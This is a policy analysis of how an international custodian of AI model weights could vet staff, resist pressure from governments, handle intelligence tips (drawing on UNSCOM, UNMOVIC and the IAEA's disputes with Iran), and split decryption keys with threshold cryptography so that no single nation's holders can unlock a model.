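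He had not asked for his job back, and by then someone else had held it for about a year. For a state that wants a release blocked or hurried, paying a former director's salary would cost very little. A custodian's statute should therefore protect its head before removal as well as after. Removal should require a finding of serious misconduct by an independent panel, followed by a vote of two thirds of all members, so that an abstention counts as a no. The head should stay in office during the inquiry unless the panel itself orders a suspension, because even three weeks could be long enough for a government to get the release blocked or hurried.

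### What a home state can still do to its nationals

Good rules on dismissal protect staff from their employer but do much less to protect them from direct pressure by their home state. The United Nations survey records exit taxes, fees for work permits and compulsory "contributions" that governments imposed on their nationals at the UN in the later 1980s, as well as arrests and limits on travel. The table matches each of the main forms of pressure with the best safeguard a custodian could offer.

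| Lever | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Visas, housing and schools for partners and children near the site | No safeguard for relatives who stay at home |
| Passport | A travel document from the custodian, and a right of residence from the host state | The employee may be unable to visit home |
| Pension | The custodian's own pension, with earlier rights transferred where the law allows | The state may withhold what it already owes |
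| Return to a job | Direct employment, and pay for a period after departure | People who want a public career at home |
| Taxes and fees | Exemption by treaty, with refunds if a state ignores it | Mostly a cost to the custodian |
| Military service | Exemption in the treaty and in the host state's agreement | A call-up after the employee leaves |
| Criminal law | Immunity for official acts, and a paid legal defence | Charges over private matters, or arrest on a visit home |
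| Duty to help intelligence services | None | The whole of it |

The exemption from military service needs careful drafting. In 1987 the state hosting the UN's commission for Western Asia wanted to conscript one of its own nationals on the commission's staff. The UN's general convention exempted staff from national service, but the commission's agreement with the host state excluded that state's nationals from the exemption. The UN's lawyers concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that they had no legal ground to object.

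Governments can influence staff with rewards as well as threats. The UN forbids staff to accept honours from any government, except for war service, and in 1987 it told an official whom France had nominated for the Légion d'honneur to wait until he had left. Waiting only postpones the reward, so a custodian could extend the ban to five years after departure and include consultancies and directorships. However, it could enforce this only against people it still owed money.

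A home state could also make the work itself a crime. Since 2022 the United States has restricted what its citizens may do to help advanced chip factories in China, wherever those citizens are. A similar rule on model weights would make it a crime for an American key holder to carry out a release that the US government opposed. Immunity for official acts should cover this, but a key holder who hoped to return to the United States might not want to rely on it.

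A custodian has no real safeguard against laws that oblige its staff to help their home states' intelligence services. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know of it. A Chinese engineer could break Chinese law by reporting an approach from Chinese intelligence, as the custodian's rules would require. Member states could promise in the treaty not to apply such laws to the custodian's staff, but nobody outside a government would know whether it had kept the promise.

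Family ties are nearly as serious a problem. A custodian can bring an engineer's children to live nearby, but it can't move the parents, siblings and everyone else a security service might pressure. The most it can do is limit each employee's access so that no one person is worth coercing, and make it easy for an employee under pressure to step back from sensitive work on full pay, without having to explain much.

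The UN found one way to penalize states for arresting its staff. Under a 1987 decision, if a state detained an official in clear violation of immunity and the official's employer could not help, the secretary-general was to ask UN bodies to suspend all but humanitarian work in that country. A custodian could similarly suspend releases to a state that was holding one of its staff. That threat would matter to a country that expected to need a model, but not to one that wanted to prevent a release.

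### Whether depositors should be able to refuse staff

States that accept IAEA inspections have some control over who comes. Under the model agreement the agency has used since the early 1970s, the director general proposes an inspector by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has thirty days to say whether it agrees. The state may also object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted. It doesn't have to give a reason for refusing, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

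Iran has used this right at moments of political tension. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it, Iran barred 38 inspectors. In June 2010 it barred two more and accused them of false reporting, which the IAEA denied. In September 2023, after Western governments had criticised Iran at the IAEA's board, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors with rare knowledge of uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of his most experienced inspectors for Iran. The agreement allowed refusals of this kind, and the IAEA could still send other people, but it could not quickly replace the excluded inspectors' knowledge.

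A depositor would have good reasons to want the same right. An AI company might find that the engineer about to test its newest model had spent six years at its main rival, and a state might have evidence against an employee that it could not publish. Companies that had no say might not deposit their weights.

But a full veto would let a depositor remove the engineers best able to notice that it had handed over an outdated or damaged model, much as Iran removed the enrichment experts. The depositor could also reject everyone from one country, and a state could reject the assessors it expected to rule against it.

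A limited right of objection would address most of the legitimate concerns. A depositor could exclude two people for each deposit without giving reasons, but only from receiving and testing its model, when the weights may be readable. A custodian with twenty specialist engineers would still have eighteen for that work. Any further objection would need evidence, and a panel of mixed nationality would have to rule on it within thirty days. Depositors should not be able to exclude release assessors or key holders, but they could ask the panel to remove one for a conflict of interest. States that had deposited nothing could not exclude anyone.

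### A vetting procedure

The custodian should employ its own investigators, of several nationalities, and never let one run a compatriot's case alone. Candidates would first disclose in writing their citizenships, close relatives, past government work, military obligations, pension rights, debts and property. Engineers from AI companies should also disclose shares and deferred pay, since still owning a large stake in a depositor is a tie at least as strong as citizenship. The custodian should usually disqualify candidates who hide a tie, but not those who merely have one.

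The investigators would then interview former colleagues and landlords, confirm degrees and jobs, and search whatever court and company records are open to them. These checks are slow, and they would catch invented careers and serious debt much more reliably than they would catch a trained agent.

The custodian should ask governments for information only about finalists who consent. It should ask the home state and every other state where the person has lived for more than a year, without revealing which post the person is to fill. It should ask for facts, such as a conviction or a dismissal, and disregard any unsupported claim that somebody is unreliable. A government's silence should count neither for nor against the candidate. The candidate should see the substance of anything adverse and be able to answer it. Some governments will therefore withhold their most secret material, and the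 custodian will sometimes hire a person they could have warned it about. That is a real loss, but without these rules an intelligence service could blacklist people in secret.

Three officials of different nationalities should decide, in writing, whether the candidate can be relied on to put the custodian's rules first and how much pressure others could put on the candidate. They should not consider the candidate's loyalty to the home state. A candidate who fails only because of the risk of pressure could still do a less sensitive job.

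People change, so staff should update their disclosures each year and go through a full review every five years. A new debt or a relative's arrest should bring the review forward. New engineers should spend their first year without access to readable weights.

When someone gives notice, the custodian should end their access to machines and keys the same day and move them to other work, or pay them to stay at home. For a year after that, they should not take a job with an intelligence service or work on a rival's version of any model they have handled. If this restriction prevents them from taking a job, the custodian should pay them for that year. The custodian can also hold its own exit interview to record what the person knows and remind them of what they may not repeat.

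Home governments will also want to interview returning staff, as the American government did with its nationals returning from UNSCOM. The contract should allow these interviews only through the custodian's approved channel and with one of the custodian's lawyers present. It should also require former staff to report any other approach during the three years in which the custodian holds back part of their pay. The rule mainly gives engineers who don't want to be interviewed a respectable reason to decline.

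Vetting would cost a modest amount. Reviewing each of the ninety staff budgeted for earlier every five years makes 18 cases a year, and checking two finalists for each of 15 annual vacancies adds 30. If an investigator can complete twelve cases a year, four could handle all 48 for about $1 million a year. Filling all ninety posts before opening would be harder because it would require 180 checks, or fifteen years of one investigator's work. The custodian would therefore need about eight investigators for the first two years.

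### Privacy and unequal treatment

Vetting does some harm even to people who pass. Ozonoff told the court that his first check had intruded on his privacy and injured his reputation, and that the prospect of another discouraged him from joining organisations and speaking freely. A custodian can reduce this harm by not inquiring into politics, religion or sexuality unless they bear on a specific threat of blackmail, but it must still ask about money and family.

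The files are also dangerous because they list the weak points of everyone who guards the weights. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which the amended loyalty order had put in charge of checks on Americans at the UN, disclosed that hackers had taken background records on 21.5 million people. A custodian with ninety employees can keep its files on paper or on a computer with no network connection. It should destroy the raw notes once a decision is final and keep only the disclosure and the written reasons, which it should destroy three years after the employee leaves.

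Most candidates whom vetting flags will be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that ten candidates in a thousand are working for a government, and that vetting flags eight of them along with one in twenty of the honest candidates. It would flag about fifty honest people and eight agents, so only about one flagged candidate in seven would be an agent. Real vetting would probably do worse. The custodian should therefore investigate flagged candidates further or offer them less sensitive posts before it rejects them.

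These mistakes would affect candidates from some countries more than others. Investigators can more easily check a life spent in Denmark than one spent in a country with closed records, and they may mistake a thin file for a suspicious one. China's intelligence law gives them a reason to distrust every Chinese candidate, and investigators who remember UNSCOM might distrust American candidates just as much. A custodian that followed this reasoning would have no staff from the two states whose models matter most, and neither state would then have much reason to trust it.

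Judging candidates by the pressure each one faces is fairer than judging them by nationality, but it still disadvantages people from some countries, because a candidate whose parents live under a harsh government really is easier to threaten. Statistics wouldn't reveal much bias in so small a staff, since ninety people from thirty countries is an average of three per country. An outside reviewer could read a sample of files each year, with names and nationalities blacked out, and assess whether the panel would have made the same decision about a Norwegian.

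## Dealing with national intelligence services

Vetting will miss some people who secretly work for a government, and another government's intelligence service may be the only outsider able to identify them. British intelligence had grounds to suspect the American eavesdropping inside UNSCOM almost two years before UNSCOM's chairman read about it. A custodian needs a way to receive such warnings without becoming as dependent on intelligence services as UNSCOM was.

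### What a custodian would need to know

A custodian can search its staff and watch its own networks, but a state preparing a theft does most of the work elsewhere. Its intelligence officers might pay off an engineer's debts, or find a flaw in the custodian's software and save it for later. The custodian would notice nothing until the attempt began. A rival state's intelligence service reading those officers' messages could warn it months earlier.

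Some release conditions also depend on facts that only governments know. Assessors judging whether Washington had good cause to cut off Fable 5, for example, would have needed to ask the American government for its evidence, or ask other governments what they had heard. Another condition might allow a release if a state secretly broke an agreed limit on training. The evidence would probably be satellite pictures of a data centre and the word of a defector. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, pointed out in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, that defectors take their stories to governments, not to inspectors.

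A custodian would need much less intelligence than weapons inspectors do, because it guards a few rooms and knows what is in them, while inspectors have to find what a state has hidden anywhere in a large country. It also holds secrets that intelligence services want, so it would risk more than inspectors do by working closely with them.

### Exchange, one-way traffic or no contact

UNSCOM exchanged information with intelligence services, for instance by giving them its recordings and getting back some of the transcripts. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear proliferation, defended exchange of this general kind if it followed a controlled procedure. A government that learns what inspectors found at a site can correct its own assessment and send a better tip next time. It can stop trusting an informant whose claims keep proving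 false, and prosecute companies that broke its export laws. It will also share more readily if it can see that the inspectors use its information well. But the institute opposed using inspectors to gather intelligence outside their mandate.

A custodian would have some reason to tell intelligence services whether their tips were correct. If French intelligence warned that somebody had bribed a technician and never heard whether this was true, it would not know how far to trust the same source again. But a custodian has little else to trade except its depositors' secrets and the details of its own defences. An exchange can also become very unequal. After the NSA took over the eavesdropping that UNSCOM had started in Iraq, the United States decided how much UNSCOM learned from it.

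Blix decided that UNMOVIC would accept intelligence but give no information in return. He had the impression that UNSCOM had received intelligence through many channels, handled by different groups. UNMOVIC would have one channel, run by an intelligence professional who could judge the material critically, because Blix thought there was almost as much disinformation in circulation as valid information. Only that person and Blix would see what came in. The government that supplied it would decide whether anyone else could see it, and whether inspectors could use it to choose a site or frame a question. Blix also promised to dismiss anyone he found working for another agency.

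He admitted that UNMOVIC might have to tell governments what it was interested in, and a question can reveal a good deal. A custodian that asked about flaws in a particular electronic lock would be telling the recipient which lock it used. Its reaction to a tip could also reveal something. A hostile service might send a false warning about one site, then watch whether the guards changed their routine. A one-way policy therefore limits what a custodian gives away but doesn't eliminate it.

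The third policy is to have no contact with intelligence services. It is the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to judge whether a particular meeting was proper. A government could not steer the custodian by choosing which facts to share with it, and depositors would have less reason to suspect it of trading their secrets. Supporters of this policy could add that the custodian should design its defences against the most capable states anyway, so a warning from an intelligence service might not change much.

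That last point holds for attacks by outsiders but not by insiders. A custodian can't suspend all its engineers, so a specific warning about one of them could be more useful than any lock. Refusing all contact with intelligence services would not stop them from approaching individual employees, and it would leave a friendly government that had learned of a plot with no official to tell. Receiving intelligence without giving any therefore seems the best of the three policies. It gives up the feedback that the institute valued, but a custodian would need tips much less often than an inspectorate does.

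### UNMOVIC's policy in 2002 and 2003

Blix took no secret intelligence until he had hired his own expert, although the United States kept showing UNMOVIC satellite pictures. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, from June 2003, he recalled receiving little intelligence at first and asking Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, for more. More arrived after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, the basis for the new inspections, in November 2002, and after President Bush met Blix and the head of the IAEA. From about January 2003, Blix had no complaint about the number of sites governments suggested for inspection.

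UNMOVIC carried out about 700 inspections, many at sites that intelligence services had named. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, complained that these sites were not interesting. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2004), the tips led to finds in only three cases: a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. Blix said that none of the three involved weapons of mass destruction. Many of the tips had come from defectors, and he thought experienced intelligence officers treated defectors more cautiously than politicians did.

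The Institute for Science and International Security had warned that refusing to share findings with governments would make inspections less effective and less credible. UNMOVIC's record partly supports this. Defectors who named sites that turned out to be empty should have quickly lost credibility, but in early 2003 they did not. However, governments did hear UNMOVIC's overall results in public. In February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. The United States and Britain invaded the following month. If they disregarded his public statements, private reports on each site would probably not have changed their minds. Nor did refusing to share findings make UNMOVIC miss stocks of weapons, since Iraq turned out to have none.

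The benefits of the policy are about as hard to measure. Iraq had often denied UNSCOM access to sites, but it never denied UNMOVIC access. Blix gave some of the credit to his inspectors' correct behaviour. He also thought the Iraqis had a valid fear that inspectors would tell foreign intelligence agencies where conventional weapons were, so that they could be targeted, and he tried hard to reassure them. However, a large American army was gathering nearby, which probably did more to secure access. Iraqi officials still sometimes called the inspectors spies despite the policy.

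Blix did not treat intelligence alone as enough to settle any question. He said in *Report by Hans Blix* that governments have many sources that inspectors lack, but that inspectors must base their reports on evidence they can examine themselves. Inspectors could search a warehouse because of a tip, but they could not cite the tip in a report as proof of what was inside.

### What makes states willing to share

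Governments may keep their intelligence to themselves if the custodian offers nothing in return. The best evidence is *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019), which argues that states often want to expose another state's violations but hold back because publication would reveal how they found out. A satellite picture shows how sharp the satellite's camera is, and a quotation from a meeting can identify the informant who attended it. An international organisation can ease this problem if it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without circulating it widely.

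To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell worldwide.

The first finding is probably more reliable. Researchers can count only the secret disclosures that eventually became known, and better protection should keep more of them hidden. If so, the real increase was larger than the recorded one. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to intelligence alone, because the IAEA also gained wider inspection rights in the 1990s, which would have discouraged secret building too.

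These results support Blix's promise that the supplier would control any further use of its intelligence. They don't show whether an organisation that also gave information back would have received even more. Carnegie and Carson also note that a state with good intelligence gains subtle influence over an organisation that relies on it. In a dispute over a release, for example, the United States could influence the custodian with genuine documents by sharing only the intercepts that supported its case.

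James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, concludes in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but is critical to verifying arms control. His argument applies to a custodian when it has to establish whether a state has broken an agreement, but much less when it is only storing files.

### Confidentiality at the IAEA

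The IAEA is the best current test of the one-way policy. Blix, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1997, said he had used the same policy there and that it had worked. Article VIII of the IAEA Statute asks members to give the agency any information they judge would help it. In a speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), Blix listed information from national intelligence services among the methods that the agency's modern inspection system took from its experience in Iraq.

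The rules on what may leave the agency are much stricter. Its staff have a duty of secrecy, and the model agreement for inspections also forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns from inspections or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The main exceptions are for staff who need the information for their work and for the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. A later agreement, the additional protocol, requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, including conditions of employment for staff and a procedure for alleged breaches. The Board approves this system and reviews it periodically. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it.

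In practice, the exception for the Board greatly weakens confidentiality. The agency sends its confidential reports on Iran to member states, and journalists usually have them within hours. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told reporters in Tehran in March 2023 that the leaks frustrated him, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). On another occasion, Iran's ambassador complained, with some justification, that the reports contained too much detail for documents that were bound to leak. A custodian should assume that anything it sends to all its members will leak to the press. It could let their delegates read sensitive details at headquarters without taking copies.

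### Iran's accusations

Iranian leaders had long accused the IAEA of helping their enemies. The accusations became much more specific on 10 June 2025, when an Iranian news agency quoted an intelligence source about documents that Iran had obtained from Israel. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source*, the source claimed that the IAEA had secretly given Israeli intelligence Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

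The documents that Iranian media then published were much less dramatic. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, described a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Grossi for a meeting, and emails between the ambassador and an academic about panel discussions. Grossi did not yet run the agency in 2016. He chaired a separate group of countries that export nuclear technology, and an ambassador in Vienna would have had ordinary reasons to see him. One Iranian outlet identified the academic as an IAEA representative, but Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) called that claim unsubstantiated.

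Grossi was also accusing Iran at the time. A confidential IAEA report of 31 May 2025 cited "conclusive evidence" that Iranian authorities had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*. The agency has not published the evidence. If the agency is right, Iran was spying on the body that inspected it. A custodian's depositors would also have a motive to spy on it, since each would want to know what it had learned about rivals' models.

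Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in by bombing nuclear sites. Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse. Grossi replied that his warnings about Iran's secrecy "could never be conceived as a justification" for war (Stickings, 2025). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote to Grossi that his failure to condemn Israel could count as "a kind of consent". Eslami was complaining about Grossi's politics, not alleging a leak, but Iranian officials have tended to treat the two complaints as one.

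According to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025), Eslami said in November 2025 that the first site struck was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, and that only the IAEA had known where it was. His claim is checkable in principle. That month, the Jerusalem Post reported, Grossi called the accusations that the agency had helped Israel to attack "lies" and said the bombed sites were publicly well known. Eslami's inference is weak, because Israel had excellent sources of its own. In 2018 its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel passed much of the contents to the IAEA.

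The stolen archive that Israel gave the IAEA helps to explain why Iran distrusts the agency. Under a one-way policy, the IAEA could properly accept the documents and question Iran about them, since it gave Israel nothing in return. But to Iranian officials, the agency must have seemed to be working from files supplied by their worst enemy. A custodian that suspended a Chinese engineer after an American tip would look much the same to Beijing, even if the tip was true.

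Iran has two better complaints. Its mission in Vienna protested that Grossi disclosed protected information without authorisation when he spoke publicly about where Iran's nuclear material was, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. Nobody disputes that he discusses Iran's stockpile in public, but whether this breaks the rules depends on where each fact came from and what the Board had allowed him to say. The agency also confirmed in September 2025 that two inspectors had taken documents, Iran International reported. That was a lapse in handling, but no public evidence connects it with a foreign government.

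On 5 November 2026 Eslami renewed the main charge, saying that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them" (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). The agency did not respond immediately. Iran has still not published any document showing that Grossi or the IAEA passed its secrets to Israel or the United States. One of the agency's many inspectors could have told a home government something in private, as UNSCOM's experts did, but this has not been established.

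### What the accusations did to access

Iran used the accusations to justify restricting the IAEA's access. By early July 2025 it had barred Grossi from the country, and its president had approved a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An adviser to the speaker of parliament accused Grossi of betraying his mandate and giving Israel the names of scientists, and accused the inspectors of spying, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025).

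Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards new inspections in September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran ended the agreement in November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding access. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, after an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but an Iranian diplomat said they would have to wait for a final deal.

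*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that, as of November, Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's highly enriched uranium, meaning the unbroken record of where it is and how much there is. Iran had about 441 kilograms of it before the first attack.

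The bombing explains the loss of access much better than the accusations do. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks. It raised confidentiality as a separate concern, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran might well have closed the sites even if it had trusted Grossi completely. Distrust of the agency made the refusal easier to defend at home, and may make it harder to reverse.

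The $20 million reward illustrates a risk that a custodian would also face. Inspectors are among the few foreigners who have been inside Iran's nuclear plants, and a public offer reaches them without an intelligence officer having to approach them. A confidential IAEA report that mentioned Iran's plea for confidentiality reached the Associated Press on the day the agency circulated it.

### Whether Iraq was a unique case

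In March 1999 Gellman asked the State Department whether spying through UNSCOM would damage arms control elsewhere. James Rubin, the department's spokesman, would not confirm any spying, but said Iraq was "a unique case in history" because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. He said UNSCOM had never been a precedent for those arrangements and need not become one.

Rubin was right about the difference. The Security Council imposed UNSCOM on Iraq after its defeat, and Iraq could not lawfully opt out. States usually accept IAEA inspections by choice, and they would join a custodian only by choice. One could also argue that the United States had an unusually strong reason to spy on Iraq, a hostile and closed country that it was bombing from time to time. Few governments would want to spy like that on a custodian full of their allies' property.

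But the difference makes spying more dangerous to a voluntary body. When Iraq accused UNSCOM of espionage, the Council could keep the oil embargo in place until Iraq cooperated. A custodian would have no such leverage over its members. A company that learned of a spy among the staff could stop depositing new models, and within two or three years the custodian's holdings would be too outdated to be of much use. The company could do this without proof of spying. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for almost a year and a half, even though it remains a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it accepted inspections.

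A depositor that left would also be in a worse position than a state that expelled inspectors. To have every copy of its weights deleted, it would have to rely on custodian staff it no longer trusted.

Other people did treat Iraq as a precedent. Blix called it almost a laboratory for new inspection techniques, several of which the IAEA adopted for use everywhere. Richard Butler's associates said he privately feared that spying under UNSCOM's cover would discredit other efforts to verify weapons treaties. A store of the best AI models from several countries would probably tempt intelligence services more than the Iraqi army's radio traffic did, and it would also tempt allies, who compete with each other in AI.

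### A contact procedure

A custodian should receive intelligence only through one office. Staffing it with three people of different nationalities would be safer than using a single person, as Blix wanted, because one official who holds all the secrets is a risk, especially if that official comes from the country that supplies most of them. Three people would cost about $750,000 a year at the ordinary professional rate. At least one should be a retired intelligence officer who can recognise a planted story. None should work alone on a tip from their home state, have access to keys or weights, or vote on a release. The custodian's head could see everything the office received.

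The office should record every contact within a day, including who spoke, what they offered, what they asked, and what the custodian did about it. The supplying government could restrict who read the substance, as it could at UNMOVIC, but it could not ask the custodian to hide the contact itself. A small panel chosen by the members should be able to inspect the log. If a depositor accused the custodian of passing secrets to Washington, the panel could check every recorded contact with American officials. This would give the custodian more to offer than a denial, though the log could not disprove a secret meeting.

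The office could acknowledge a tip but not report what came of it. Where possible, it should send its own questions to several governments at once, in general terms, so that no single service learned what the office was worried about. The one exception to the rule against giving governments information should be for malicious software found on the custodian's machines. The custodian should send the technical details to every member and depositor at the same time, after removing anything that identified a model, so that all of them could protect themselves and no government was favoured.

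The custodian should check a tip more thoroughly before taking action it cannot undo. Suppose Japanese intelligence reports that somebody has bribed an unnamed engineer to copy a model within the week. The custodian can stop all work on readable weights for 72 hours and search its logs. If the tip is false, the custodian loses three days of testing. If the tip names an engineer, the custodian can move that person to other work on full pay while it investigates. It should not dismiss anyone without first telling them the substance of the charge, because a government could otherwise remove an honest engineer with a single false tip.

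A release needs stricter rules because nobody can reverse it. Intelligence should count towards a release decision only if all the assessors can examine it and a second, independent source supports it. Two allied services may be repeating the same defector's claims, so the office should ask each where it got its information and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to count them as one source. Some true claims will fail this test, which will sometimes delay a release. Governments could also abuse warnings to cause delay, so an unconfirmed warning should delay a release only once, and for no more than 72 hours.

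Nobody outside the office, not even the head, should discuss the custodian's work with an intelligence official. The ban should apply at dinners and embassy receptions, and in "background" conversations with former colleagues. Staff can't always tell who works for an intelligence service, so they should report any unexpected interest in their work. They would not be at fault for having attended a dinner where someone showed such interest. The head should also avoid public remarks about any depositor's model or where the custodian keeps it, even when journalists have already printed the details.

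## Dividing control so that no one state's nationals suffice

Since vetting and warnings will not catch everyone, a custodian should also divide control so that no individual, and no group of nationals from one state, can unlock a model. To do this, the custodian encrypts each model with a key, a secret number without which the file is useless, and splits the key into shares.

### How to split a key

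In a threshold scheme, any *k* of *n* shares restore the key, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. In Shamir's method, each person keeps one number as a share. Doing the same with ordinary locks is impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present, which would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

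The method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to restore it. The custodian uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps round after 10, as a clock does after 12, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. It picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step:

- Ana gets the value after one step: 7 + 3 = 10.
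- Ben gets the value after two steps: 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps to 2.
- Chloe gets the value after three steps: 7 + 9 = 16, which wraps to 5.

The custodian then erases the key and the slope. Ana and Ben can restore the key together. Going from her 10 to his 2 takes a rise of 3, so the slope is 3, and one step back from 10 gives the key, 7. Ana cannot restore it alone. A key of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a key of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and each of the eleven possible keys has its own matching slope. Since the custodian chose the slope at random, all eleven keys remain equally likely to Ana.

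A threshold of three uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola, and a threshold of six uses a curve with five random coefficients. A real key is a number of up to 78 digits, which is too long to guess.

A custodian should split the key and not the model, because each share is about as long as the secret. Nine shares of a 2.8-terabyte model would fill about 25 terabytes, while nine shares of its key would fit on one sheet of paper. The custodian can also issue new shares of the same key, which is useful after a breach. It should give nobody more than one share. Shamir notes that a company could give its president several, but a custodian's head who held three would be worth a bribe three times as large.

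The scheme is weakest when the holders combine their shares. The machine that does this briefly holds the whole key, and whoever built it could have designed it to keep a copy. According to ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), newer methods can decrypt a file without reconstructing the key, because each holder's device does part of the calculation. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit such methods to NIST, the American standards agency. By mid-October NIST had received 60 preliminary proposals, but the full submissions, with specifications and working code, were still to come. A custodian that opened soon would probably have to reconstruct the key on one machine.

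### The Forethought proposal

Forethought's note of January 2026 applies this idea to AI weights, though for an international project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, not for a custodian. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights and, if engineers can make this work, no one could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The main purpose is to stop the United States, which would host half of the project's computing power, from seizing the resulting AI.

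Two thirds of nine is six, so six founders can unlock a model. Any four can block it by refusing, because only five then remain. The first five states on the list are the Five Eyes, whose intelligence services work closely together. As a bloc, they need one more founder to unlock a model and can block one on their own. Forethought chose them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those arrangements would make the project easier to start, but they also make the five states poor checks on one another.

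The project's voting rules would give the United States a veto over any release of weights, but the unlocking rule would not. A decision to release weights would need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. However, it would hold only one of the nine parts, so six other founders could still unlock the model against its wishes.

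An American veto would make a custodian useless to a country that wanted insurance against an American cut-off. A custodian should let its release assessors decide, and have its key holders check only that the decision is genuine and followed the rules. The key holders should also be the custodian's own staff, because a government that held a share of the key could refuse to use it for any reason, while an employee who did so would be breaking an oath.

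### The odds of a corrupt majority

Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine key holders, all of different nationalities, independently has a one in ten chance of serving an outside interest. The chance that exactly *j* of them do so is the number of ways to choose *j* people from nine, times 0.1 to the power *j*, times 0.9 to the power 9 − *j*.

For six holders, this is 84 × 0.000001 × 0.729, or 0.0000612. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine gives 0.0000642, or 0.0064 per cent. The chance of exactly four is 126 × 0.0001 × 0.59049, or 0.00744, and the chance of exactly five is 0.00083. Four or more are enough to block a release, and the chance of that is therefore 0.83 per cent.

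Suppose the five holders from the Five Eyes act as one and share a single one in ten chance of acting improperly. They can unlock a model if at least one of the other four joins them, and the chance of this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or 3.4 per cent. Either the five or the other four together can block an unlocking, so the chance of a block is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 10 per cent. An improper unlocking is now more than 500 times as likely as before, though no individual is less trustworthy.

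| Key holders | Shares needed | Chance of improper unlocking | Chance of improper blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, all independent | 6 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| Nine, with five acting as one | 6 | 3.4% | 10% |
| Nine, with five acting as one | 7 | 0.52% | 10% |
| Nine, with two acting as one | 6 | 0.028% | 1.7% |

Raising the threshold to seven makes improper unlocking less likely but does not prevent blocking. No threshold can solve both problems when one bloc has five of the nine shares, because the bloc can by itself unlock a model if the threshold is five or lower, or block unlocking if it is five or higher.

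Changing the membership works much better. The last row keeps the American and British holders and replaces the other three from the Five Eyes with, for example, a Brazilian, an Indian and a Swiss. If the American and the Briton act together, they need at least four of the other seven to unlock a model, and the chance of finding them is 0.27 per cent. Multiplying this by the 0.1 chance that the two do act together, and adding the chance that six of the other seven unlock it without them, gives 0.028 per cent. This still assumes that the holders from Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands are independent of Washington, which they might not be in a crisis. A custodian should therefore consider alliances as well as nationality when choosing holders, and probably include one from China.

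The figures for unlocking overstate the danger in one respect, because six corrupt holders could steal a model only if they served the same or compatible interests. Blocking a release requires no such agreement, since four holders can stop it even if each refuses for a different reason.

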